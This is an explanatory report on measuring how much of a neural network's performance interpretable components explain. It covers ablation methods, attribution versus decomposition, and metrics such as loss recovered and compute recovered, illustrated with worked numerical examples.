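# Splitting a neural network's performance into interpretable components

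## Neural networks, their performance and their parts

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which automatic training adjusts until the program does well at some task. Nobody writes the rules that the program ends up following. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those rules by taking a trained network apart and working out what the parts compute. An account of one part, or of one example, can be convincing without showing how much of the network it covers. Splitting the network's performance into interpretable components is a way to measure that coverage. The measure is how well the model would still perform if one kept only the parts that somebody understands and disabled or replaced everything else.

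How a network's performance divides among its parts depends on how one measures performance, what one counts as a part and, less obviously, what one substitutes for a part after removing it. Most of the research is on language models that use the transformer design, as current chatbots do.

### From a sentence to a prediction

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and spread the probability over many thousands of them. Here each word can stand for one token.

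The model uses two kinds of numbers to turn text into probabilities, weights and activations. Weights are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Activations are the intermediate results the model computes from a particular input, so "So long and thanks for" produces different activations from a weather report. Most weights are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that the model uses to turn one list of numbers into another by multiplying and adding.

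Much later work relies on the description of the transformer in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first uses a table to convert each token into an embedding, a vector (a long list of numbers) that represents the token. At each token's position, the embedding is the starting value of a running total called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in, and the layers have no other channel between them. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

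Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads, which run in parallel with separate weights. At the position of "for", a head computes how much attention to give each word up to that point, mixes information from those words in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream at "for". One head might add the information that the previous word was "thanks". Without such transfers, the model could use only the word "for" to predict the next word. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer with no layers can at best learn which token tends to follow which.

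The other kind of layer, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each position separately, and its units are called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in the stream by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. One common choice, the ReLU, changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation, which scales a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the stream. Many recent models use neurons that multiply two such sums together, but each neuron still has one activation and one output vector. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers.

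After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at "for" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The final stream is thus a plain sum of the embedding, the output of every head and the output of every MLP layer. This sum does not generally show each part's share of the performance, because later parts take the output of earlier parts as their input. For example, switching off a head in the second layer changes what the neurons in all the following layers compute. The probabilities also do not change in proportion to the scores.

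### Measuring performance

The usual measure for a language model is the cross-entropy loss. For a single prediction it is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, with the sign reversed:

loss = −ln(probability of the right token)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and if it gave a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. A model's loss on a body of text is the average over all its tokens, which for these two would be 1.50, and a lower loss is better. Because of the logarithm, halving the probability of the right token always adds 0.69 to the loss on that token, whether the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.02 to 0.01. No model reaches zero loss on ordinary text, since a phrase like "So long and thanks for" can continue in several ways. Some studies instead report accuracy, the share of cases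 in which the model's most probable token is the right one. Accuracy is coarser, because a token's probability can fall a lot while it remains the most probable.

Cross-entropy compares a model with the text. To compare two models with each other, say an original and a cut-down version of it, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With P for the original's probabilities and Q for those of the cut-down version, it is

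KL(P‖Q) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × ln(P(token) / Q(token))

The KL divergence is zero when the two models give every token the same probability, and positive otherwise. Suppose a cut-down model leaves "all" at 0.44 but swaps the probabilities of "the" and "that", giving "the" 0.08 and "that" 0.33. If the text continues with "all", both models have a loss of 0.82, but the KL divergence between them is 0.35. Over a large dataset, the swap would probably affect the average loss too, because some texts continue with "the". Still, improvements on some tokens can cancel out harm on others, so two models with the same average loss may disagree considerably. KL divergences cannot cancel out because they are never negative.

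### What counts as a part

A component is any part into which someone divides a model. A transformer's layers, heads and neurons are natural candidates, but Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that these do not always match single computations that a person could interpret. They call it "not obvious" how best to divide a network. In the attention layers of the small language model they studied, the components they found typically spanned several heads.

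The choice of parts can change what a study finds. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined five language models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. The models had between 234 and 1,188 parts when divided into attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when divided into MLP neurons. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they selected the 10 percent of parts that scored as most important, then measured what share of these belonged to a common core, the parts selected in at least half of the examples. With one of their two scoring methods, the median share was 88.6 percent for heads and blocks and 3.9 percent for neurons.

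A second test reversed the ranking. Disabling one task's core heads and blocks hurt performance on that task about as much as disabling another task's core heads and blocks did, whereas disabling its core neurons mainly hurt that task. Some of this contrast is almost inevitable. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so it will hold something useful for almost any input and will keep being identified as core whatever the task. A finding such as "the model uses the same parts every time" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of part it refers to.

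Researchers can also choose units that are not part of the network's architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the simplest kind of nonzero matrix, and two vectors determine it. For example, u = (1, 2) and v = (3, 1) give the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), each a multiple of v. This matrix takes the dot product of an input with v and multiplies u by the result. For the input (1, 1), the dot product is 3 + 1 = 4, so the output is 4 × (1, 2) = (4, 8). Each rank-one matrix therefore responds to one pattern in the input and outputs one pattern. The sum may include more of these matrices than the weight matrix has rows or columns, which matters if networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions.

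### Superposition

Researchers came to suspect that neural networks have interpretable parts by looking at individual neurons. Some neurons in image-recognition networks clearly responded to one thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. Others, which researchers call polysemantic, responded to several things with no apparent connection. A famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

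One proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (roughly, properties of the input) than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Each feature then corresponds to a direction, a pattern of activation across many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that this can happen in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover them. When every feature was always present, the network stored the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

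The pentagon has a cost. Neighbouring directions lie 72 degrees apart, so switching on one feature makes each neighbour look as if it were on at about 0.31 of full strength. A nonlinear function with a suitable threshold can filter out a false reading of that size. When several features are on together the false readings add up, and the filter no longer copes. This is why the result depends on sparsity, which means that most values are zero on any given input. (People also call an explanation sparse if it needs only a few components for each input.)

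Elhage, Hume and their co-authors cautioned that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". The hypothesis nevertheless had a large effect on the field. If it holds for large models, several concepts overlap in a single neuron, and researchers could study neurons one at a time for years without identifying the concepts. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which are separate networks that re-express the original network's activations or computations using a large dictionary of learned features.

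That reasoning is now disputed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network behind much of the early evidence, and blamed flaws in its architecture and weak tools instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in language models are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), also on language models, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases.

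### Switching a part off

Researchers usually measure how much a unit of any kind matters by ablating it, which means switching it off or overwriting its value and seeing how the output changes. A transformer cannot run with a value missing, so another value must replace it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 at the word "for" in "So long and thanks for". Zero ablation sets it to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some reference dataset, perhaps 1.5. Resampling ablation sets it to the neuron's activation on another input drawn at random, which might be 0.2 from a sentence about trains. In each case, the new value carries no information about the original sentence.

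Each method can mislead. Zero ablation may set a component to a value it rarely takes, so later layers may fail only because their input is unlike anything in training. This problem arose in the experiments in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), where a cut-down model needed more components to keep performing well under zero ablation.

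An average can be just as unnatural. A component that is always at either 0 or 6 may average 3, a value it never takes. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, which presents a method for testing explanations by random swaps, describes a model that estimates some quantity and happens to guess higher whenever one unimportant component is at its mean. Mean ablation makes that component look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and seems to improve the model on data where it guesses too low.

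Resampling at least inserts a value that the component actually produces, which is one reason given in the appendix for preferring it. But the value comes from a different input. An activation from the sentence about trains may push the model towards railway words, and the damage then comes from both losing true information and adding false information. Li and Janson (2024) call these two effects deletion and spoofing in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*.

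They also estimated the size of the second effect. For each component, they searched for the constant that did the least damage and compared that damage with what the usual methods caused. They tested GPT-2 small, a small language model, on unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go to a store, Mary hands over an apple, and the text stops just before the recipient's name, which the model correctly gives as "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. All four methods delete the same information about the prompt, so most of a typical component's apparent importance under the usual methods came from the value the experimenters put in. A constant tuned on one narrow task may carry some information about the task itself, which could make the lowest damage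 look slightly too small, but the gaps are large.

Which ablation method does more damage also varies between networks. In the image networks studied in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean.

Given a loss, a type of component and an ablation method, one can run the experiment from the opening paragraph. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran a version of it on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many small MLP blocks, or "experts". On every pass they set the weakest 92.2 percent of the activations in those experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9 percent. However, they kept the strongest activations whether or not anybody could explain what those neurons were doing. The number of neurons that must be kept can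 also be very large. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in 23 open models and counted the neurons each model needed per token. From the smallest to the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining one prediction of the largest model neuron by neuron, to within that margin, would therefore mean accounting for about 286,000 neurons.

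## How decomposition differs from attribution and feature explanation

Knowing which 286,000 neurons to keep does not explain any of them. Researchers use "explain" for at least three activities, and only one produces something that can run in place of the model.

Attribution gives each input or component a number for how much it influenced an output, usually for a single example. Feature explanation gives a single unit a short description, such as "responds to curves". Decomposition divides the model into components and specifies how they combine to reproduce the model's behaviour. The result is a program, so one can run it on new inputs, switch off some of its components, and compare its outputs with the original model's.

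### Two components and one output

Suppose a model has two components with values a and b, and its output is the larger of the two, max(a, b). If both values are 1 on some input, setting either one alone to 0 leaves the output at 1. The leave-one-out method, which scores each component by how much the output changes when only that component is removed, therefore gives both a score of zero. But setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

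Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a cooperative game, avoid this result. One starts with everything off, switches the components on one at a time, credits each with the change it makes on arrival, and averages the credits over every possible order. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 1 and gets a credit of 1, and b then adds nothing. If b comes first, b gets the whole credit. The average is one half each. For n components the formula is

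φᵢ = sum over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of components that leaves out i. |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the output with only those components on. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the components in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values both imply a prediction of the output for each combination of components switched on and off. The leave-one-out prediction is the full output minus the scores of the components that are off, and the Shapley prediction is the sum of the scores of the components that are on.

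| Switched on | Actual output | From leave-one-out scores | From Shapley values | From the rule max(a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| b only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No pair of fixed scores can be right in all four rows, because a's contribution depends on whether b is present. The rule is right in every row, and it also gives an output for values outside the table, such as a = 3 and b = 2.

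Quite different rules can produce the same scores. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) calculate Shapley values for the product of two inputs that are both 1. Each input gets one half, the same as under max(a, b). But either component alone is enough to produce the output under max(a, b), while multiplication needs both. An engineer who wanted to disable the behaviour would have to switch off both components under max(a, b) but only one under multiplication, and the Shapley values do not show which rule applies.

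The Shapley–Taylor index, an extension of Shapley values that Sarpong and Commey describe, can repair the scores by adding one for the pair. For max(a, b) it gives 1 to a, 1 to b and −1 to the two together. These scores predict all four rows, but they are just the on/off rule in another notation. The difficulty is the number of scores. In the comparison of five language models described earlier, the largest count of attention heads and MLP blocks was 1,188, which makes 705,078 pairs, and some rules involve three or more components at once.

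Feature explanations also leave open how a network combines its units. Suppose somebody finds that a is on when a text mentions a train and b is on when it mentions a station. Both labels could be correct for every text, and the output could still be the maximum of a and b, their product, or anything else. Much well-known work in interpretability consists of such labels. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) lists vision components that detect curves or objects, and groups of components in language models that encode sentiment or parts of speech. Such a label describes when a unit is active, but not how the rest of the network uses the unit or how much worse the model would do without it.

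### Scoring the inputs

Most attribution methods were made to score inputs, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that six existing methods had a common form. Each explains a prediction with a simple additive model

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

in which zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if it is absent. They proved that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions within this form. The scores must add up to the model's output on the full input, an absent input must get zero, and an input's score must not fall when the model changes in a way that raises its contribution or leaves it the same.

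These are conditions for dividing credit fairly, and none of them requires g to match the model when only some of the inputs are present. People's intuitions seem to agree with the conditions. Lundberg and Lee told participants a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together received one dollar for each question the best man got right, 5 dollars in all. The participants' splits matched the Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0 dollars much better than they matched the other methods. A sponsor who paid the men these amounts separately would produce the same scores, so no one could tell from the scores that the payment depended on a maximum.

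Exact Shapley values are also expensive, since the number of sets doubles with every added input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a cheaper method called integrated gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one nudges an input. On its own it can mislead, because the output may have levelled off. In one of their examples, the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is not 0. Integrated gradients therefore average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

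IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives x a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With several inputs, the scores always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline. According to the paper, the method takes 20 to 300 runs of the network for an image, whereas the exact Shapley calculation would involve every ordering of its pixels.

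Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even on very simple functions. For min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because the smaller input determines the output all along the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Changing the baseline can also change the scores. For the product of two inputs at (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients give one half each from a baseline of (0, 0) but 0 and 1 from a baseline of (1, 0). The baseline has the same role as the substitute value in an ablation. They also cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two methods' scores for the same prediction was below 0.5. Researchers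 have also found disagreements over components in real circuits.

A more basic obstacle to taking a network apart with attribution is implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues require of attribution methods. It means that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that attributions must therefore ignore every aspect of how a model is built. For example, one network might compute max(a, b) as b + ReLU(a − b), using one neuron, while another computes it as ½(a + b + ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)), using two. Their outputs always agree, so any implementation-invariant method must score their inputs identically. That is sensible for somebody who wants to know which symptoms led to a diagnosis, but it means that these scores, however accurate, can't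 show which of the two networks produced them.

### Scoring the components

Applying attribution to the components avoids this limit, because the scores then depend on what is inside. The direct way is activation patching, which swaps a component's activation h for its value h′ on another input, as resampling ablation does, and records the change in the output. It takes one run per component, which is slow for a model with 350,208 neurons. Attribution patching estimates the same change from the gradient:

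change in output ≈ (h′ − h) × ∂f/∂h

If the component's activation is a vector, one multiplies entry by entry and adds up the products. The model runs once on each of the two inputs, and a single backward pass (the calculation that training uses to find gradients) then gives the estimates for all components.

The estimate is linear, so it can be badly wrong for large changes. In the max(a, b) example, if a = 1 and b = 0.9, the output equals a near that point, so the formula predicts that setting a to 0 will lower the output by 1. The output actually drops by only 0.1, because b is then the larger value. The estimate can also be too low. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of an attention head that puts almost all its attention on one word. Small changes to the head's input hardly alter these proportions, so gradients through it systematically underestimate the effect of removing an earlier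 component.

Shah and colleagues developed a method that comes much closer to decomposition. They define a component model as any simple function that predicts a network's output on one example from a list of which components are switched off. In the version they tested, which they call component attribution, this function is linear:

predicted output = b + the sum of wᵢ over all components i left on

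They learn the scores wᵢ from many ablations of random groups, rather than computing them from a gradient or from single ablations. Their main image network was a ResNet-50 with 22,720 convolutional filters, which are small pattern detectors that scan across an image. For each test image, they used 100,000 trials, each with the weights of a random 5 percent of the filters (about 1,136) set to zero. In every trial, they recorded the score for the correct class minus the highest score for a wrong class. They then used ordinary linear regression to find the wᵢ that best fit these results.

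They tested the weights on new random groups. The correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over images, was 0.65. Leave-one-out, the best of four simpler methods, reached 0.34. The other three, including a version of the gradient estimate that used changes in weights, did no better. On a smaller network with 2,306 filters, the correlation was 0.74 when they removed 10 percent of the filters, as in the trials used for fitting, and 0.68 when they removed 15 percent.

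These numbers are impressive for a method that ignores interactions between filters, and the scores have practical uses. Switching off eight filters cut the ResNet-50's accuracy on pictures of chain-link fences from 66 to 20 percent while preserving its overall accuracy, which is evidence that the scores identify filters that matter for the behaviour. But a correlation of 0.65 corresponds to only about 42 percent of the variation in the outputs, and for max(a, b) even the best linear fit is off by 0.25 in each of the four on/off cases.

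Component attribution is a borderline case because it predicts what the network will do with many parts missing, and Shah and colleagues checked those predictions on ablations not used for fitting. But each set of scores applies to only one image. Getting scores for a new image requires running the original network through thousands of ablations again, so the scores cannot replace the network. The figures above also come from tests that left at least 85 percent of the filters on. Testing whether a few understood components would be enough requires switching off most of the network, and accurate predictions when most of the network is on are weak evidence about that case. Shah and colleagues' broader definition also allows nonlinear component models, which could do better. One that contained the rule max(a, b) would be exact for the toy example.

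### Dividing predictive fit among the inputs

The scores described so far divide up a model's output, whether or not that output is correct. *Feature Importance for Predictive Accuracy* (Hentschel, 2026) uses medical tests to distinguish three questions: which tests are worth including when building a diagnostic model, why the finished model gave a patient a particular diagnosis, and which tests made its diagnoses more accurate across patients. The third question is separate because a test can strongly influence diagnoses and still make them less accurate.

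Hentschel's method divides the accuracy itself. For a model that predicts a quantity, it starts from the improvement in mean squared error over always guessing the average. Write y for the true values and ŷ for the predictions, both measured from their averages, and suppose that ŷ is a sum of parts ŷⱼ, one for each input feature. The improvement is then 2 Cov(y, ŷ) − Var(ŷ), and feature j's share of it is

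Cⱼ = 2 Cov(y, ŷⱼ) − Cov(ŷ, ŷⱼ)

Covariance, written Cov, is the average product of two quantities measured from their means. The shares add up exactly to the improvement.

For instance, suppose four houses are worth 3, 1, −1 and −3 relative to the average. A model adds a term for floor area, which is 2, 2, −2 and −2, and a term for the garden, which is −1, 1, −1 and 1. Its predictions are 1, 3, −3 and −1. Guessing the average every time would give a mean squared error of 5, and the model's error is 4, so the improvement is 1. The formula gives floor area a share of 4 and the garden a share of −3. Attributing the predictions to the two terms would show that the garden term moved every estimate up or down by 1, but only a comparison with the true values shows that it increased the error.

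For models that output the probability of one of two classes, Hentschel derives an exact formula for the log loss, the two-class form of the cross-entropy loss that language models use. Every share is an average over examples, so it has a standard error, which one can use to tell a real contribution from a chance result on a small sample. *Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance* (2022) instead uses Shapley values to split any measure of performance among the inputs, and a method called loss change allocation splits the changes in loss during training among the weights.

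A linear regression is the sum of its terms ŷⱼ, so those terms are literally its parts. Hentschel notes that nonlinear models, which include neural networks, generally have no closed formula for the shares of the original inputs, so one must add up small effects numerically along a path, much as in integrated gradients. The resulting shares can sum exactly to the network's performance without showing how it arrived at its predictions.

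Hentschel also allows the parts to be internal activations instead of inputs, provided that the prediction is a sum of them. A transformer's final residual stream is such a sum, so one could in principle divide performance among the outputs of its heads and MLP layers in a similar way, though the steps between the stream and the probabilities would need some care. That would attribute performance to components, which is close to the subject of this report, but it would still take each component's output as given and leave out how later components depend on earlier ones.

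### Attribution graphs and computational graphs

An attribution graph records dependencies between components. Its nodes are the components that mattered for one prediction, and each link has a number for how strongly an earlier component influenced a later one. The graph is easy to mistake for a wiring diagram of the network's reasoning.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue against that reading and apply their argument to graphs in their own study. In their view, a full explanation of a network's behaviour should amount to an algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's own. It should take the form of a computational graph, in which every node has a function that turns the values it receives into the value it passes on, so that one could work out the output from the input by hand. An attribution graph gives the strength of each link but no functions at the nodes, so nobody can compute the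 model's output from it without going back to the original model. They conclude that their explanations of the model's behaviour are incomplete.

In the toy example with a = b = 1, a graph with Shapley values on its links has two links of strength one half leading to the output, whether the output is the maximum or the product of a and b. The graph is therefore not enough to predict the effect of changing a to 0, which leaves the maximum at 1 but reduces the product to 0.

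Bushnaq and colleagues also defend using these graphs as a basic picture of how information flows between components. This defence seems right, though limited. A graph that traces a prediction to a dozen components shows a researcher where to look, and the researcher can test it by switching off the source of a strong link and checking that the output changes. In a network with hundreds of thousands of parts, finding the dozen may be most of the work, but the researcher still has to find the functions. The study's preliminary look at how components interact inside neurons suggests that the interactions may be simpler than in the worst case, though Bushnaq and colleagues describe this as far from definitive.

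The criticism does not apply to the components, which Bushnaq and colleagues obtained by splitting the model's weights. One can add the components back together and run the result. A single study can thus contain a decomposition that reproduces the model's outputs and an attribution graph, built from those components, that cannot.

### What a decomposition has to achieve

Being able to run the parts is not enough either. Shah and colleagues observe that the question of how a network's components combine has a trivial answer: they combine the way the network combines them. They call this answer "correct but not satisfying". A network treated as a decomposition of itself reproduces its own performance perfectly, but we learn nothing about how it works.

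Bushnaq and colleagues describe a failure at the opposite extreme. For each training text, one could make up a separate component that reproduces the model's output on that text and stays inactive on all others. This decomposition would match every training output using only one component at a time. But it would be a lookup table that one could build without examining the model's internals, and it would be useless on new text.

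A useful decomposition must pass several tests at once to avoid both extremes. Its components must recombine into a model that behaves like the original. Bushnaq and colleagues use a strict version of this test, in which the components must add up to the original weights as well as reproduce the outputs. Any one input should also need only a few components, which rules out presenting the whole network as its own explanation.

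To exclude the lookup table, Bushnaq and colleagues also require that the components an input does not need be removable in any combination, not just all together. Running a component that only another text needs should then leave the output roughly unchanged. This also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the model's output on one text and a second set accounts for its output on another, running both sets together should still give roughly the right output on each text. Without this property, explanations that work for individual predictions could contradict each other when combined.

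Each component must also be readable, meaning that a person can say what it responds to and what it does. This is the hardest test to make precise. Bushnaq and colleagues require their components to be simple, but acknowledge that nobody has a principled, general measure of how simple a component's computation is. A simple component may still be unreadable, because it could respond to a single pattern in the activations that corresponds to nothing a person would recognise.

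Finally, researchers should measure how much of the original performance the whole decomposition preserves, on data they did not use to find the components. This score means little without the other tests. The cut-down Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored well while running on a small share of its activations, but it would fail the readability test because nobody had to explain any of its neurons.

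## Scores for how much performance is explained

To measure how much performance a decomposition preserves, researchers usually replace some parts of the original model with reconstructions from interpretable components, then run the original and this replacement model on the same text. Suppose the original has a loss of 2.0 and the replacement a loss of 2.2. A rise of 0.2 is hard to judge on its own, so researchers often convert it into a percentage. For these two losses, three reasonable conversions give 98 percent, 93 percent and 11 percent.

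### Loss recovered

The usual conversion is called loss recovered:

loss recovered = (baseline loss − explained loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The explained loss is the replacement model's loss, here 2.2. The baseline loss is the loss of a replacement that explains nothing. The score is 0 percent if the explained loss equals the baseline loss, and 100 percent if it equals the original model's loss.

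Many studies get their baseline by zero-ablating the activations that the replacement model reconstructs, which raises the loss to 12 in this example. The score is then (12 − 2.2) / (12 − 2.0), or 98 percent. Another possible baseline is a table of token frequencies, which gives each token a probability equal to its share of the training data, regardless of the preceding text. If the table has a loss of 5, the score is (5 − 2.2) / (5 − 2.0), or 93 percent.

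The formula is equivalent to 1 minus the rise in loss divided by the gap between the baseline and original losses. A worse baseline widens the gap, so it raises the score. A loss of 12 is worse than the 10.8 produced by giving every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability. The word-frequency table, which contains no part of the network, scores 70 percent against the zero-ablation baseline.

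The score also depends on where in the network the replacement goes. Zeroing the whole residual stream at some depth destroys everything the model has computed about the text so far, while zeroing one attention layer might raise the loss only from 2.0 to 2.3. A reconstruction of that layer with a loss of 2.2 would then score 33 percent, although it raises the loss as much as the reconstruction that scored 98 percent.

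Scores for single components need similar care. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between researchers, one participant describes a head in GPT-2 small that mostly lowers the probability of repeating earlier words. This behaviour explained 77 percent of the head's effect on the loss, while a more specific description of the mechanism explained 30 to 40 percent. Both figures are shares of one head's effect, which is a small part of the model's performance.

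*Causal scrubbing* uses a different baseline, which keeps the model's outputs but shuffles which correct answers they go with, on the grounds that the least informative hypothesis about a model is that its outputs are unrelated to its inputs. A confident model is then often confidently wrong, so the baseline is worse than an uninformed guess. In one experiment, on a small network that checks whether brackets balance, an explanation scored 72 percent even though a constant guess would have had a lower loss. According to the appendix, the percentage can be negative or exceed 100 and is "not very meaningful as a fraction".

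Loss recovered can still be useful for comparing two explanations of the same part of the same model, as long as the baseline stays fixed. But a score of 98 percent does not mean that only 2 percent of the model remains to be explained. Bushnaq points out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that nobody can tell how good a reconstruction is from this score without also knowing the original loss and the baseline, which papers do not always report.

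### Compute recovered

An alternative score is based on how much training it would take to get a model as good as the replacement. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. Bushnaq and colleagues define compute recovered as the share of the original model's training compute that it had used when its loss matched the replacement's.

Suppose the original's loss during training followed the curve

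L = 1.5 + 0.5 · C^(−0.15)

where C is the fraction of the compute used so far. At the end of training C is 1 and the loss is 2.0. The 1.5 is a floor that the loss would approach with unlimited compute. To find where the curve passed 2.2, one subtracts 1.5 and divides by 0.5, which gives C^(−0.15) = 1.4. The solution is C = 1.4^(−1/0.15), or about 0.11. By this measure the replacement model has thrown away 89 percent of the training.

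| Replacement model's loss | Loss recovered, zero ablation | Loss recovered, word frequencies | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 98% | 53% |
| 2.10 | 99% | 97% | 30% |
| 2.20 | 98% | 93% | 11% |
| 2.50 | 95% | 83% | 1% |
| 3.00 | 90% | 67% | 0.07% |

Compute recovered is much harsher than loss recovered near the top of the scale because training has diminishing returns. On this curve, reducing the loss from 5.0 to 4.5 takes less than three times as much compute, while reducing it from 2.5 to 2.0 takes about a hundred times as much. Loss recovered counts the two steps equally. Bushnaq criticizes linear scores for the same reason, arguing that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0.

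The easiest reductions in loss come mostly from learning things like common words and basic syntax, which even weak models learn, while people want to understand large models because of what weak ones lack. This is a reason not to count every unit of loss equally, regardless of how hard it was to remove. A participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* observes that, measured from a mean-ablation baseline, GPT-2 small is already most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation could therefore recover most of GPT-4's improvement in loss over that baseline without explaining anything that GPT-4 can do and GPT-2 small cannot.

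The invented numbers are close to a real case. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. They replaced the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which uses only a few features at a time, and ran the remaining layers. The result scored 98.2 percent against zero ablation, but its loss was what one would expect from a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. Gao and colleagues put the first number in a footnote and argued for the second measure, because zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a very poor explanation can score well against it.

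That 10 percent was the best result Bushnaq knew of when writing about the problem, and Bushnaq guessed that most sparse autoencoders would score between 1 and 10 percent, or lower. It also came from replacing the stream at only one depth. Following a computation from one layer to the next requires inserting several reconstructions at once, and their errors may add up. More recently, Bushnaq and colleagues reported about 82 percent for their weight components in a small language model, with all the components switched on. They noted that few studies report compute recovered, so there is little to compare this with.

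One practical reason is that outsiders often lack the training records of the model they are studying and have to estimate the curve from other models, and the score is sensitive to that estimate. In the invented example, moving the floor from 1.5 to 1.0, while keeping the exponent and the final loss of 2.0, would raise the score from 11 to 30 percent, and moving it to 1.7 would lower the score to 3 percent. Definitions also vary. Gao and colleagues asked how much compute it would take to train a separate model to the same loss, rather than how much GPT-4 had used when it passed that loss. A well-planned smaller training run usually reaches a given loss with less compute than a large one stopped partway, so their version should tend to give lower scores.

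Compute recovered also doesn't show which abilities the replacement model has lost. A replacement for GPT-4 that scores 10 percent may fail on quite different texts than GPT-4 did early in training. Bushnaq suggests that people who build such models should talk to them to find out how they are worse. The score measures damage to the model, not the share of GPT-4 that the features explain. It measures damage better than loss recovered does, and I see no good reason for a study with access to the training curve to leave it out.

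### Recovering the loss with word counts

Dmitry Vaintrob's essay *Dmitry's Koan* further illustrates the problem of scale with n-gram models. An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens in a row. To predict what follows "So long and thanks for", a 3-gram model looks up every place where "thanks for" occurs in its training data and counts the next words, without using a neural network. N-grams of up to three or four tokens account for most of the gap in loss between an untrained transformer and a Llama model with 80 billion parameters. Nobody would accept these counts as an explanation of Llama, so recovering most of the loss is not enough to make an explanation good.

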